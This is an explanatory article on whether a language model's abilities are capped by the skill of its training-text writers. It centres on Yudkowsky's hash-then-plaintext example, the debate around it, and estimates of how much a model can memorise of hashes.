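# Is a language model's ability limited by the skill of the people who wrote its training text? The hash-cracking example and its limits

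## What the claim says, and what is needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, such as web pages, books, articles and computer code, most of it written by people. ChatGPT and Claude both use models of this kind. Many people reason that if everything a model learned came from human writing, it cannot become more able than the humans who wrote it. This ceiling claim appears in research papers, business plans and casual conversation. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a blog post, opens with someone making the claim at a housewarming party and dropping it a few minutes later.

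The claim sounds like a single thesis. People use it for at least three, and evidence against one can leave the others standing.

### How a model learns from text

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of making a model, it might receive "The cat sat on the" from the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". If each word is one token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, perhaps about one half for "mat", about a quarter each for "sofa" and "floor", and almost zero for "wrench". The model is then scored by a penalty called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the writer actually used. Measured in bits, the penalty is 1 for a probability of one half, 2 for a quarter, and 10 for 1 in 1,024. An algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction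 that would have made the penalty smaller, and the process continues on more text. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a critic of language models, puts the usual amount of text at about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading twelve hours a day some 400,000 years to read. The resulting model is called a base model.

Log loss doesn't measure the truth or quality of the text. If a writer got a sum wrong, the model's loss is higher when it assigns a low probability to the wrong answer.

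A language model writes by sampling. The model computes probabilities for the next token, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. A setting called temperature changes the odds of the draw. At temperature 1, the software uses the learned probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, so "mat" rises from one half to two thirds, while "sofa" and "floor" drop to one sixth each. Close to zero, the software almost always picks "mat".

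### Three claims under one name

The ceiling claim can mean any of the following. A "source" here is a person or program whose output is in the training data.

- (a) The training task rewards no skill above the writers'. Once a model can do what they did, more skill cannot lower its log loss.
- (b) The text a model produces cannot be better than its best source.
- (c) A model cannot acquire an ability that no writer showed.

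Version (a) is about the pretraining task. One kind of text that takes more skill to predict than to write would refute it, even if no existing model had that skill. Version (b) is about the model's output. Testing it requires scoring the model and the people who produced its training text on the same scale, which is easy for chess players with ratings and very hard for essayists. Testing version (c) requires finding an ability in the model and showing that it was nowhere in the training data. When the data is a large part of the web, the second step takes most of the effort.

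One version could fail without the others. Suppose a model can tell from the first line of an essay which mistakes the writer will make. The writer has no such skill, so (a) is false, but (b) still holds because the model reproduces those mistakes when it imitates the essays. Or suppose a model plays better chess than anyone in its data only because it leaves out the occasional blunders that each player makes. Then (b) is false, but (c) still holds because some player could have found each of those good moves. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) classifies the ways an imitating model can outperform its sources. It covers cases of this sort and expressly leaves "skill discovery" for future work.

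The claim also depends on whom the model is supposed not to exceed. The average writer is a low bar, and the best single writer is a higher one. How much higher depends on whether the comparison is within one field or across all of them, since a model that only equalled each specialist in their own field would already know more than any individual alive. Humanity as a whole is the highest bar, and the natural test of it is a problem nobody has solved. *The Limit of Language Models* contains a cautious form of the claim at this level, that it may be impossible even in principle to learn from text about features of the universe of which humanity is completely ignorant. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on AI safety, suggests a more unusual limit, that a model predicting people might produce work beyond any human it has seen, but nothing beyond "any conceivable human".

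### The argument from a perfect learner

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, described the intuition behind the claim in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If a system learns to predict what people do, it seems that "you can only copy people". Sutskever disputed this, arguing that a good enough predictor could extrapolate to a person wiser than any who exists. But the intuition also has a proper mathematical argument behind it, which is the strongest support for the ceiling claim.

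Go back to the cat. Suppose that, of all the writers who began "The cat sat on the", half continued with "mat", a quarter with "sofa" and a quarter with "floor". A model with exactly those probabilities pays 1.5 bits on average. A bolder model that gives "mat" 90 per cent and the other two 5 per cent each pays about 2.24 bits, because it suffers badly whenever the answer is "sofa" or "floor". No set of probabilities does better than 1.5. In general, with p for the data's distribution and q for the model's,

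expected log loss = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p), the entropy, is the average surprise in the data itself, and no model can remove it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. So the best possible model reproduces its sources, including their quirks and errors. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that "the true data-generating process is a perfect model of itself". They reject the inference people often draw from this, that a model can learn nothing its sources did not use. Their argument uses epiplexity, their measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

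Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the argument into a theorem about skill. In their setting k experts answer questions, and each answer in the data comes from an expert picked at random. The learner has unlimited data and may choose any function at all. Minimising log loss then gives it the average of the experts' distributions,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)],

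where f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. Now score every answer. The learner's expected score is the mean of the experts' expected scores, and a mean cannot be larger than the largest number that went into it. Two doctors who are right 90 and 60 per cent of the time, answering equally often, yield a model that is right 75 per cent of the time.

The proof is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than it seems to. It establishes version (b) for a perfect learner sampled at temperature 1 whose experts all answer the same questions equally often. Under these assumptions, plain sampling gets the model only as far as the average expert. Zhang and colleagues themselves show that a lower temperature can break the result, and they note that it might also fail if some experts answered certain questions more often than others. The proof has almost no bearing on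 version (a), because it identifies the lowest possible loss without estimating how much skill a model needs to reach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, focuses on that gap in his reply to the ceiling claim. Version (c) needs the further premise that a system which reproduces its sources' behaviour can have no ability they lacked.

### Who holds it

The most prominent proponents are Silver and Sutton, two specialists in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they wrote that imitating humans "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". The full sentence is hedged with both "likely" and "in isolation", and amounts to a guarded form of version (c) with humanity as the yardstick. They give a historical illustration, in which a system that learned to reason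 from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by testing ideas against the world, and a system that cannot do so becomes, they write, an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

David Silver has since acted on this view by leaving Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company whose goal is superintelligence. According to a person familiar with his thinking, cited by Kahn (2026) in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, that means smarter than any human and potentially smarter than all of humanity, which are two different standards. Investors put $1.1 billion into the company's first funding round in April 2026, Europe's largest ever at that stage, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans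 from Google DeepMind*. The British fund Sovereign AI (2026) said it invested because of the prospect of learning "beyond the limits of human-generated data".

Others set the ceiling far lower. In a November 2024 post, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, advised people to think of asking an AI as "asking the average data labeler", meaning someone paid to write or grade example answers. *Assistance not usurpation*, a paper on creative work, argues that next-token prediction has an "insurmountable novelty ceiling" because models favour frequent patterns, which is close to version (b).

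David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, has offered an apparent proof that a language model's creativity is capped. As PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity* explains, he treats creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty, and within a language model more of one means less of the other. The continuation "mat" is effective but stale, while "red wrench" is novel but useless. If novelty equals one minus effectiveness, the product can never exceed a quarter. But that limit comes from scoring the choice of a single continuation, and it does not carry over to a whole work. A new mathematical proof, for example, can consist of steps that are each quite probable given the steps before them. Reports also differ on where the cap lies. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* quotes a statement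 that puts it at "the level of an average human" and also gives the finding as somewhere between amateur and professional, while the University of South Australia (2025) announced that models will never rival the most creative individuals. These claims need different tests, because a model could exceed the average human and still fall short of the most creative people.

The critics closest to version (c) concede more than their headlines suggest. According to Xataka, LeCun says that language models have gigantic memory and retrieval but do not invent new solutions. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind accepts that they can do induction and deduction, including deriving theorems from given axioms, but in his position paper *LLMs can't jump* he denies that they can make the leap to new axioms. 冷眸 (2026) summarised the paper for Chinese readers in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*. Zahavy's example is general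 relativity. Newton's theory had almost no observed error when Einstein replaced it, so a learner would have had almost no error to reduce. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, holds that a machine outside the scientific community can never make a genuine discovery, but he allows that computers can find things humans cannot in closed domains such as chess or mathematics. A new theorem proved by a language model would therefore not refute Zahavy or Collins.

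### Training after pretraining

Companies seldom offer the public a base model. They train it further after pretraining, and for years the main method relied on people's opinions of its answers. As Sutskever described it to Patel, developers use human judgements to train a reward function, a program that scores answers, and the model then learns from the scores its own answers receive. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses an automatic check, such as a test or a proof checker, instead of human opinion.

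Version (a) concerns only pretraining, but today's models also go through later stages of training. Some people think those stages hardly matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes commenters who regard them as extra layers on a machine that still basically predicts tokens, and Zhang and colleagues assume for their analysis that a model's knowledge and capacities already come from log loss. Silver and Sutton think human ratings impose their own limit, because a model cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. Kahn's example is a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The expert commentators thought it was a mistake, but it proved a key to winning the game.

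When a finished chatbot does something no human has done, this counts against (c) as a statement about the whole system, but it does not show which stage of training produced the ability. Testing (a) therefore requires either a base model or an argument about the loss itself.

### What a hash function does

The best-known argument of that kind uses hash functions. A hash function turns an input of any length, the plaintext, into a string of fixed length, the hash. MD5, a widely known one from the early 1990s, always gives 128 bits, usually shown as 32 characters from 0–9 and a–f. For the word "hello" the result is

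5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592

and for "Hello", with a capital letter, it is

8b1a9953c4611296a827abf8c47804d7.

The two strings match in only one of their 32 positions. Two random strings would match in two on average, so you can't tell from the hashes that the inputs were nearly identical. But the same input always produces the same hash, on any computer, in a tiny fraction of a second.

Recovering an input from its hash is harder than computing the hash. Similar inputs have unrelated hashes, so a guess that is almost right looks no better than one that is completely wrong. For a well-designed hash function, the only practical way to invert a hash is to try inputs until one matches, which is quick for a short common word and hopeless for a long random string. Cryptographers call such a function one-way because it is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. A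 person who picks a plaintext, computes its hash, and writes down the hash first and the plaintext second has done only the easy computation.

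## The hash example: predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In early 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in a forum comment that predicting human text arbitrarily well can require arbitrarily high, superhuman intelligence. As a quick demonstration he pointed to lists that give each hash before its plaintext. He thought such a list must exist somewhere on the internet, and probably in the training data of OpenAI's GPT models too. His second demonstration, about scientific papers from future years, depends on facts about the world instead of computation. When another user called these oversimplified conjectures, Yudkowsky answered that they were folk theorems, meaning results that specialists take for granted although no one has published a proof.

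Yudkowsky returned to the example that April in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), where he asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He thought the difficulty of that task does not stop at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of the text. Along with the hashes, he gave the example of a list in which each line contains the product of two prime numbers, then the first prime, then the second.

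Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy. Recovering 83 and 97 from 8,051 means trying divisors until one works, and nobody knows a practical method for primes hundreds of digits long. The person who writes the list avoids this by picking the primes, multiplying them and putting the product first. Anyone predicting the list has to factor the product to find the first prime, and can then find the second by division. Yudkowsky was making a point about the difficulty of the task, and did not expect a language model to manage it. He wrote that GPT "obviously isn't going to predict that successfully" when the primes are large.

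### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky presents the argument through examples. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some text follows from what comes before it, but working it out takes a lot of computation.
2. A model that works it out gives the right token a higher probability than a model that guesses, so its log loss is lower.
3. The person who wrote the text did not need to be able to work it out.
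4. Therefore log loss keeps rewarding skill beyond the level the writer needed.

The second premise is the definition of log loss, and the third holds because the writer had the plaintext before the hash existed. The first premise needs more care, because plenty of text is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to skill. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* compared simulating a coin toss with predicting one. A simulation is good enough if it comes up heads half the time, while predicting a particular toss is much harder. But if the text contains no clue to the result, no amount of skill can bring the average loss on the toss below 1 bit, which is part of the entropy H(p).

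A hash is different because it almost determines the plaintext. Infinitely many inputs share each hash, but in a list of ordinary passwords only one of them will be plausible. The entropy of the plaintext given the hash is therefore close to zero, so the model's loss on the plaintext is almost entirely D(p‖q), the part that a better model could avoid.

Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, explained why a text can be harder to predict than to write. He argued that if every text gave causes before effects, a predictor would never need to do better than the process that produced the text. But texts often report an outcome before the details behind it. A list of hashes followed by their plaintexts is an extreme case, because hashing a plaintext takes little computation, while recovering it from the hash is practically impossible.

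### The cost in bits

Suppose someone draws a password from a list of a million words, all equally likely, and prints its MD5 hash followed by the word. The model has the list of words but has never seen this pair. Specifying one word out of a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. Guessing blindly among the 16 possible characters at each position gives a loss of 4 bits per character, or 128 bits over the hash's 32 characters.

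A predictor with unlimited computing power can hash all million words before the line begins. Only those million hashes can appear, out of 2¹²⁸ possible ones, so its loss on the hash is about 20 bits. Nearly all of that loss falls on the first five characters, since 16⁵ is just over a million. After the sixth character, usually only one candidate is left, so the rest of the hash adds almost nothing, and the word after it adds 0 bits.

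Suppose a model can hash a given word but cannot search through the list. The writer used roughly this skill, with a computer's help. The skill doesn't help when the hash comes first. The model's loss is then 128 bits on the hash and 20 on the word, the same as for a model that cannot relate hashes to words at all. If the writer had printed the word first, the model's loss would be 20 bits on the word and 0 on the hash.

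| Order on the page | Model | Hash | Word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, then word | Unlimited computing power | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hash, then word | Can hash a given word, cannot search | 128 | 20 | 148 |
| Hash, then word | Cannot relate hashes to words | 128 | 20 | 148 |
| Word, then hash | Can hash a given word, cannot search | 0 | 20 | 20 |

For the unlimited predictor, the pair contains 20 bits of surprise whichever half comes first, but for a model with the writer's skill, the order changes the total by 128 bits.

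The search requires no insight into MD5. An ordinary laptop can hash a million words in about a second and pick out the one that matches. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because a language model can do only a little for each token. It produces each token in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers. Yudkowsky put GPT-4's forward pass at 200 serial steps, "or however many layers it's got". In pretraining, the model also can't write out intermediate steps, because the word comes immediately after the hash.

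More search lowers the loss, even when the search is incomplete. Given the hash, a model that could test 1,000 of the million words would lower its average loss by only about 0.02 bits. A model that could test half of them would find the right word half the time and have a loss of about 19 bits the rest of the time, for an average of about 9.5 bits.

A longer password widens the gap. Sixteen random letters and digits allow about 5 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take around 1.5 billion years. The writer still has to compute only one hash. Yudkowsky's "arbitrarily high" is literally true in the sense that, for any given amount of computing power, someone can quickly write a line that takes more than that to predict.

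### Choosing what to write

Yudkowsky contrasts language models with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator network makes examples, a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. If the generator has to produce a convincing list of hashes and plaintexts, it can pick a word, hash it and print the hash first, just as a human writer would. This works even if the discriminator can compute MD5 and checks every line. A language model in pretraining can't do this, because it has to predict a word that someone else has already picked.

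A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that a trained model will print a random, meaningless hash followed by unrelated text, even if it is able to produce a valid pair. In principle, the model could choose a phrase internally, compute its hash, and print the hash followed by the phrase, as the generator does, but training discourages this. When there are too many possible phrases to hash in advance, the model's chosen phrase will almost always differ from the one in the training text, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes. For each character of the hash, assigning 90 per cent probability to one of the sixteen possibilities and dividing the rest equally among the others results in an average loss of about 6.8 bits, compared with 4 bits for assigning all sixteen equal probability.

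Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought GANs were a poor choice for the contrast. A conditional GAN has to complete a given text in a way that looks human, which Christiano called even harder than next-token prediction. Given a hash, the generator would have to find a plaintext that matches it, and it could not hedge by spreading its probability over a million words. The GAN's task is easy in Yudkowsky's example because the GAN can choose the hash.

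### A murder mystery and other cases

Ilya Sutskever has illustrated the same asymmetry with a murder mystery. Near the end of the novel, the detective gathers everyone together and says "the murderer is", and the next word is a name. The author chose the murderer before planting the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from them. If there are eight suspects and all seem equally likely, the reader's prediction loss on the name is 3 bits. For a reader who has solved the case, it is close to zero.

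The mystery novel is an easier example to follow than the hash, but a weaker one. Because authors usually write mysteries that an attentive reader can solve, predicting the culprit's name takes no more than human skill. Writing a good mystery may well be harder than solving it. The novel still shows how much reasoning a single token can depend on, and Sutskever draws a general lesson from cases like this. In a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network trained to predict the next word accurately in many different texts is learning a world model. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he describes accurate prediction as the way "you operationalize understanding". Yudkowsky credits him with a shorter version, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of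 which the text is a shadow.

Those processes need not be human. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between two copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Even if a person typed the moves onto a web page, a model would need to learn chess at Stockfish's level to minimise its loss on them, so the typist's skill does not set the limit. The model would still not have to surpass all its sources, because Stockfish is one of them. Predicting the hash list, however, requires a skill that none of its sources has, whether person or program.

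*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a mid-2026 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, makes the argument with an example it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of a disease they do not understand. They record that a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later has a fever. The doctors only had to wait and see what happened, but a model would need some theory of the disease to predict the fever. That theory requires knowledge of the world that the text may not contain, a doubt that does not arise with a hash.

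A difference in time can also make predicting a text harder than writing it. Yudkowsky points out that people spend hours or days on much of what they publish, while the model has to predict each token in one pass. His example is a rap battle, which a person can write in an hour and a model would have to predict on the fly. Since people also improvise rap battles, as several commenters replied, a polished legal contract would have been a safer example.

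### Kulveit's objections

The day after the post appeared, Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, published a long comment on it. He agreed that the task of predicting the internet does not stop at human level, calling this "clearly true", but thought much of the post's reasoning was confused or wrong.

His first complaint was that you can learn very little about a system from the loss function that produced it. People who try to predict winning lottery numbers are attempting an impossible task, but that doesn't show how clever they are. Later in the thread he offered a million dollars to anyone who could prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. The offer gave readers a very hard task and a large reward, but presumably didn't make them any smarter.

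Christiano made a similar point with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher that nobody knows how to break. Playing perfectly requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing about cryptography, and it would be silly to call it brilliant just because the game is hard. Christiano agreed that predictors could become much smarter than humans in the limit, but guessed that reaching GPT-4's actual loss is much easier than doing what humans do as well as they do it.

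Yudkowsky had already accepted the distinction they were drawing. In the exchange that followed his original comment, he said that any limit on a model's intelligence would come from the trainer and not from the loss. A reader defending him in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that Kulveit was looking at the lowest point of the loss function, which no real system will reach. Yudkowsky's argument, the reader said, depends only on the loss still falling when a model's abilities match a human's.

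That defence works as long as "falling" means that a more capable model would have a lower loss. But training may not be able to find that model. Training changes a model in small steps, and a nearly correct attempt at cracking a hash does not lower the loss, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to cracking it.

Kulveit's second objection was that people and language models have limited resources, so they have to use them where they reduce error most. Yudkowsky had imagined someone making up nonsense words, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind so powerful that it gives "mongo" a 20 per cent chance after hearing the first three. He said that GPTs were not at that level. Kulveit replied that such a mind belonged "in the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods", and that any mind we could realistically imagine would not waste much capacity on obviously random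 text. He also argued that systematic human errors are worth predicting, often by imitating whatever process causes them, while predicting someone's random slips is more like predicting the lottery.

A rough calculation supports his objection in the case of hashes. Suppose a training set of 30 trillion tokens contained a million pairs like the one in the worked example. Cracking every one would save 128 bits a pair, or about four millionths of a bit per token when averaged over the whole set. Almost any small improvement in predicting ordinary prose would save more. But the objection applies only to skills that are hard to learn and rarely useful. One forum user, replying to Yudkowsky's original comment, worried that such a far-fetched example might make superhuman abilities seem remote, when easier ones are within reach, such as picking up statistical regularities that nobody has thought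 of. The user mentioned that people had learned to reconstruct what someone typed from a recording of the keyboard, and expected text to contain many similar clues that no one has noticed.

The longest argument was over Yudkowsky's claim that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit thought this was a category error. According to a widely held theory, the brain learns by constantly predicting its sensory inputs, which Astral Codex Ten describes as a close but not exact parallel to next-token prediction. That task has no upper limit either. A friend of Kulveit's helped analyse the collision data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, and Kulveit counted even that as a human brain predicting its inputs. Comparing the two tasks requires saying how well each must be done, and then neither ranks as harder overall, because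 a human would fail at GPT-4's task at GPT-4's level and GPT-4 would fail at the human one. Similarly, people don't conclude that a phone is smarter than a person because it can store a random 50,000-digit number that the person can't memorise.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was answering "Nope" to people who say that a model trained to imitate human text has no reason to acquire abilities humans lack. He agreed that the broader comparison would be false but did not think he had made it. Kulveit accepted that answer to those people but still considered parts of the argument invalid.

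Later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* continued the dispute. One reviewer accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Another reader thought the sentence was fine, since playing chess or calculating digits of pi is also a harder task than matching human skill at it. A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's confirms that this was the intended meaning. Read this way, the sentence is true, but it no longer supports the post's next claim, that models trained on the harder task would probably not think as humans do. A task can allow for superhuman skill and still lead a model to copy human methods for a long time before it needs any others. The hash argument does not depend on the claim about how models think.

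### Which versions of the claim survive

The example refutes version (a), that the training task rewards no skill above the writers'. A model with the writer's skill has a loss of 148 bits on the pair, and one with more computing power can have a loss as low as 20. Version (a) also fails if the comparison is with humanity as a whole instead of the individual writer, because with a long random password nobody alive could do what the loss rewards. The refutation doesn't depend on any language model ever cracking a hash.

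Some people hold version (a), including software engineers. A commenter called BabyBeluga recalled giving the hash example to skilled Google engineers who believed that even enormous networks must stop at human level, because the internet is human-level intelligence. The engineers then conceded the point.

The hash example removes one of the main reasons for believing version (c), that a model cannot acquire an ability no writer showed. Many people infer (c) from (a), reasoning that a model would never develop a skill it did not need for imitation. But (c) could still be true for other reasons. Someone can accept that the loss rewards breaking SHA-256, a newer and stronger hash function than MD5, and still be confident that no model will ever do it, as most cryptographers would expect. Nobody can do the task, which makes the example a clear argument about the loss but poor evidence about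 what models will be able to do. Evidence against (c) has to come from skills that the loss rewards and that a model can learn through training.

The hash example hardly affects version (b), which is about the quality of what a model writes. Even a perfect predictor, left to write its own list of hashes and passwords, would produce one no better than a person could make with a short program. Its extra skill would show only if someone gave it a stranger's hash and asked for the password. A commenter called titotal raised the same difficulty about chess, arguing that a future model trained only on human games would try to predict what Magnus Carlsen would play, and that Stockfish, which looks for good moves, would beat it easily. Shlomi replied that many game records name the winner before listing the moves, so a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level if its prompt began by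 stating that its side wins. titotal conceded that such a model might one day beat the best human, but still thought it would only be matching patterns in human games.

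## Recognising a known hash is not reversing one

A chatbot given the MD5 hash 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592 may well answer "hello". "Hello" is a very common word, and many web pages print it next to its hash. The model probably learned the pair from such pages, as it learned the capital of France, rather than reversing the hash as in Yudkowsky's example.

A chatbot can arrive at a right answer about a hash in at least four ways, which show very different things about its ability.

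| What happens | What it needs | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: the model has seen the pair before | The pair in the training data, usually many times, and room to store it | Memory |
| Forward computation: the model works out the hash of a given input | The rules of the hash function and a long series of steps without a mistake | The ability to follow a procedure exactly |
| Guessing and checking: the system hashes likely inputs until one matches | A good list of candidates and a great many forward computations | Knowledge of what people tend to choose, plus computing power |
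| Inverting the function itself: the system gets from hash to input much faster than trial and error | A mathematical weakness that nobody has found | A major discovery in cryptography |

Many chatbots can also search the web for the hash or run code that tries a whole word list. A test of the model's own ability has to be run with these tools off.

### Looking up what someone else has hashed

Recall needs no intelligence. In 2007 an intruder broke into Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge, and created an account. The blog's software stored the MD5 hash of the account's password, and one of the bloggers wanted to know the password itself. The blog post *Google as a password cracker* describes how the blogger wrote a short script that hashed every word in a dictionary, then tried adding numbers to the end. The blogger then tried a Russian dictionary,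 because the intruder's code contained comments in Russian, but none of these attempts produced a match.

The blogger then typed the hash into Google, which returned a genealogy page about people with the surname Anthony and a house advert signed by an Anthony. Both pages had the hash in their web address, because programmers sometimes use the hash of a name as a file name. The password was "Anthony". Google had only matched the hash against stored text, which worked where the script had failed because other people had already hashed that name and put the result online.

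The security company SensePost had already tried to do this on purpose. Its *Google as an MD5 Cracker* (2007) describes a script that served pages for Google's crawler to index, so that the search engine would hold the table of hashes. Dedicated websites now offer this kind of lookup. One of them, *Protocol* at passwordrecovery-io.pages.dev, compares any MD5 hash with rockyou, a list of 14.3 million common passwords.

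Anecdotes of language models naming the plaintext of a common hash are easy to find, but there are few published measurements of how often they do it. The closest test goes from text to hash instead. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for studying when a model needs a tool, and one of its 18 kinds of task is to give the hash of a given text. The easy questions use well-known short strings such as "hello". The medium ones use phrases such as "machine learning", whose hashes a model is less likely to have memorised. The hard ones refer to five made-up hash functions with non-standard constants.

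Sun and colleagues put the hash task under "Do I know this?", separate from arithmetic and tests of following a procedure, so they too treat a right answer about "hello" as memory. They tested six open models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable internal numbers that training sets. Without tools, accuracy was 69.4 per cent on easy questions, 54.4 per cent on medium ones and 15.5 per cent on hard ones. These figures are averages over all 18 kinds of task, including questions such as the capital of France, and the paper gives no separate score for hashes. The hard hash questions also cannot measure computation, because the example gives only the name of an unknown function, which is not enough to compute it.

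Sun and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict whether a model would fail without a tool, using the model's internal activations from before it answered. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models may therefore carry some internal sign of which answers they have memorised, though the researchers caution that the classifier could be detecting how difficult a question looks.

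### How much a model can store

A model can't memorise the string behind every hash, because the full table would be too large. For example, there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, strings of eight lower-case letters and digits, and specifying one takes log₂(36⁸), or about 41 bits. A table that gives the right string for each hash therefore needs about 117 trillion bits, or 15 terabytes, even without the hashes themselves.

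That would fit on a few hard drives, but a model can store far less. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training models on random data, which has no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising it. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The experiments covered hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model that cannot compute MD5, a table of hashes is much like this random data.

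Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who put the capacity for facts at about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the approach of Morris and colleagues with small models and random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The table shows how many parameters a model would need under each estimate, for the full set of eight-character strings and for the rockyou list. It allows 41 bits for every leaked password, which is probably too many because people choose predictable passwords.

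| | All 8-character strings | Leaked passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 2.8 trillion | 14.3 million |
| Bits in total | 117 trillion | 590 million |
| Parameters at 3.6 bits each | 32 trillion | 160 million |
| Parameters at 2 bits each | 58 trillion | 300 million |
| Parameters at 0.8 bits each | 146 trillion | 740 million |

A model with 70 billion parameters, the largest that Sun and colleagues tested, could hold about 250 billion bits at the most generous rate. The password list would take up about 0.2 per cent of that. The full table would be far too big to fit, and each extra character makes it 36 times larger.

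In principle the full table can be compressed to a page, because the MD5 program fits on one and determines every entry. But using the program to find the input behind a given hash means searching through possible inputs. A model that can't do that search has to store the entries one by one.

Besides having room to store a string, a model has to see it often enough to remember it. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) looked for traces of hashes in BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. It compared the model's loss on each of a set of hashes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site included in the training data, with its loss on random strings. The difference was reliable only for hashes that occurred at least 90 times.

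The test detects a weak form of memory. It shows that a string is more familiar to the model than a random one, much as a person can recognise a face without knowing the name. To name the plaintext, the model must also remember which plaintext goes with the hash. Wei and colleagues found that such traces fade as the training data grows and hold up better in larger models, so the threshold of 90 will vary from model to model. Still, a search for the MD5 hash of "password" returns thousands of pages, while the hash of an obscure password may appear on only a few, so a model probably recognises far fewer hashes than it has room for.

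### Why the order on the page matters

Suppose a tutorial prints "hello" and then its hash. In pretraining, learning to predict the hash from the word lowers a model's loss on that page, but learning to predict the word from the hash does not. Someone with a printed table of words and hashes can search either column, but a model that has only read the word before the hash may fail when given the hash and asked for the word.

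Researchers call this the reversal curse. A model trained on many pages that state "A is B", always with A first, may fail to answer what B is. This applies to facts learned in training, since a model can usually use a sentence in both directions when it is in the prompt. Training on pages that give a pair in both orders also helps. Common hashes probably appear often in both orders, because tutorials tend to put the word first and Yudkowsky's lists put the hash first.

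A model that correctly gives the hash of "hello" has not shown that it can name "hello" from the hash. Reciting an MD5 hash also requires remembering more, since all 128 bits must be right, while picking one password out of 14.3 million takes about 24 bits.

### Computing a hash takes many steps

A model that has never seen a word's hash could still compute it by following MD5's public rules. For a short input, MD5 starts with four 32-bit numbers and updates one of them at each of 64 steps. Each step applies a logical function to three of the numbers, adds the result to the fourth number, a piece of the input and a constant, rotates the bits, and then adds one of the first three numbers. Each step needs the previous step's result, so a computer cannot run the steps in parallel.

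A model's number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence in a single forward pass. The models Sun and colleagues tested have between 28 and 80 layers. MD5 has 64 steps, each of which needs several operations in a row, and SHA-256 is more complicated. The model also can't spread the work over the 32 characters of the MD5 hash it prints, because even the first character depends on nearly all the steps. However, a layer can do more than one elementary operation, so comparing layers with steps does not prove that the task is impossible.

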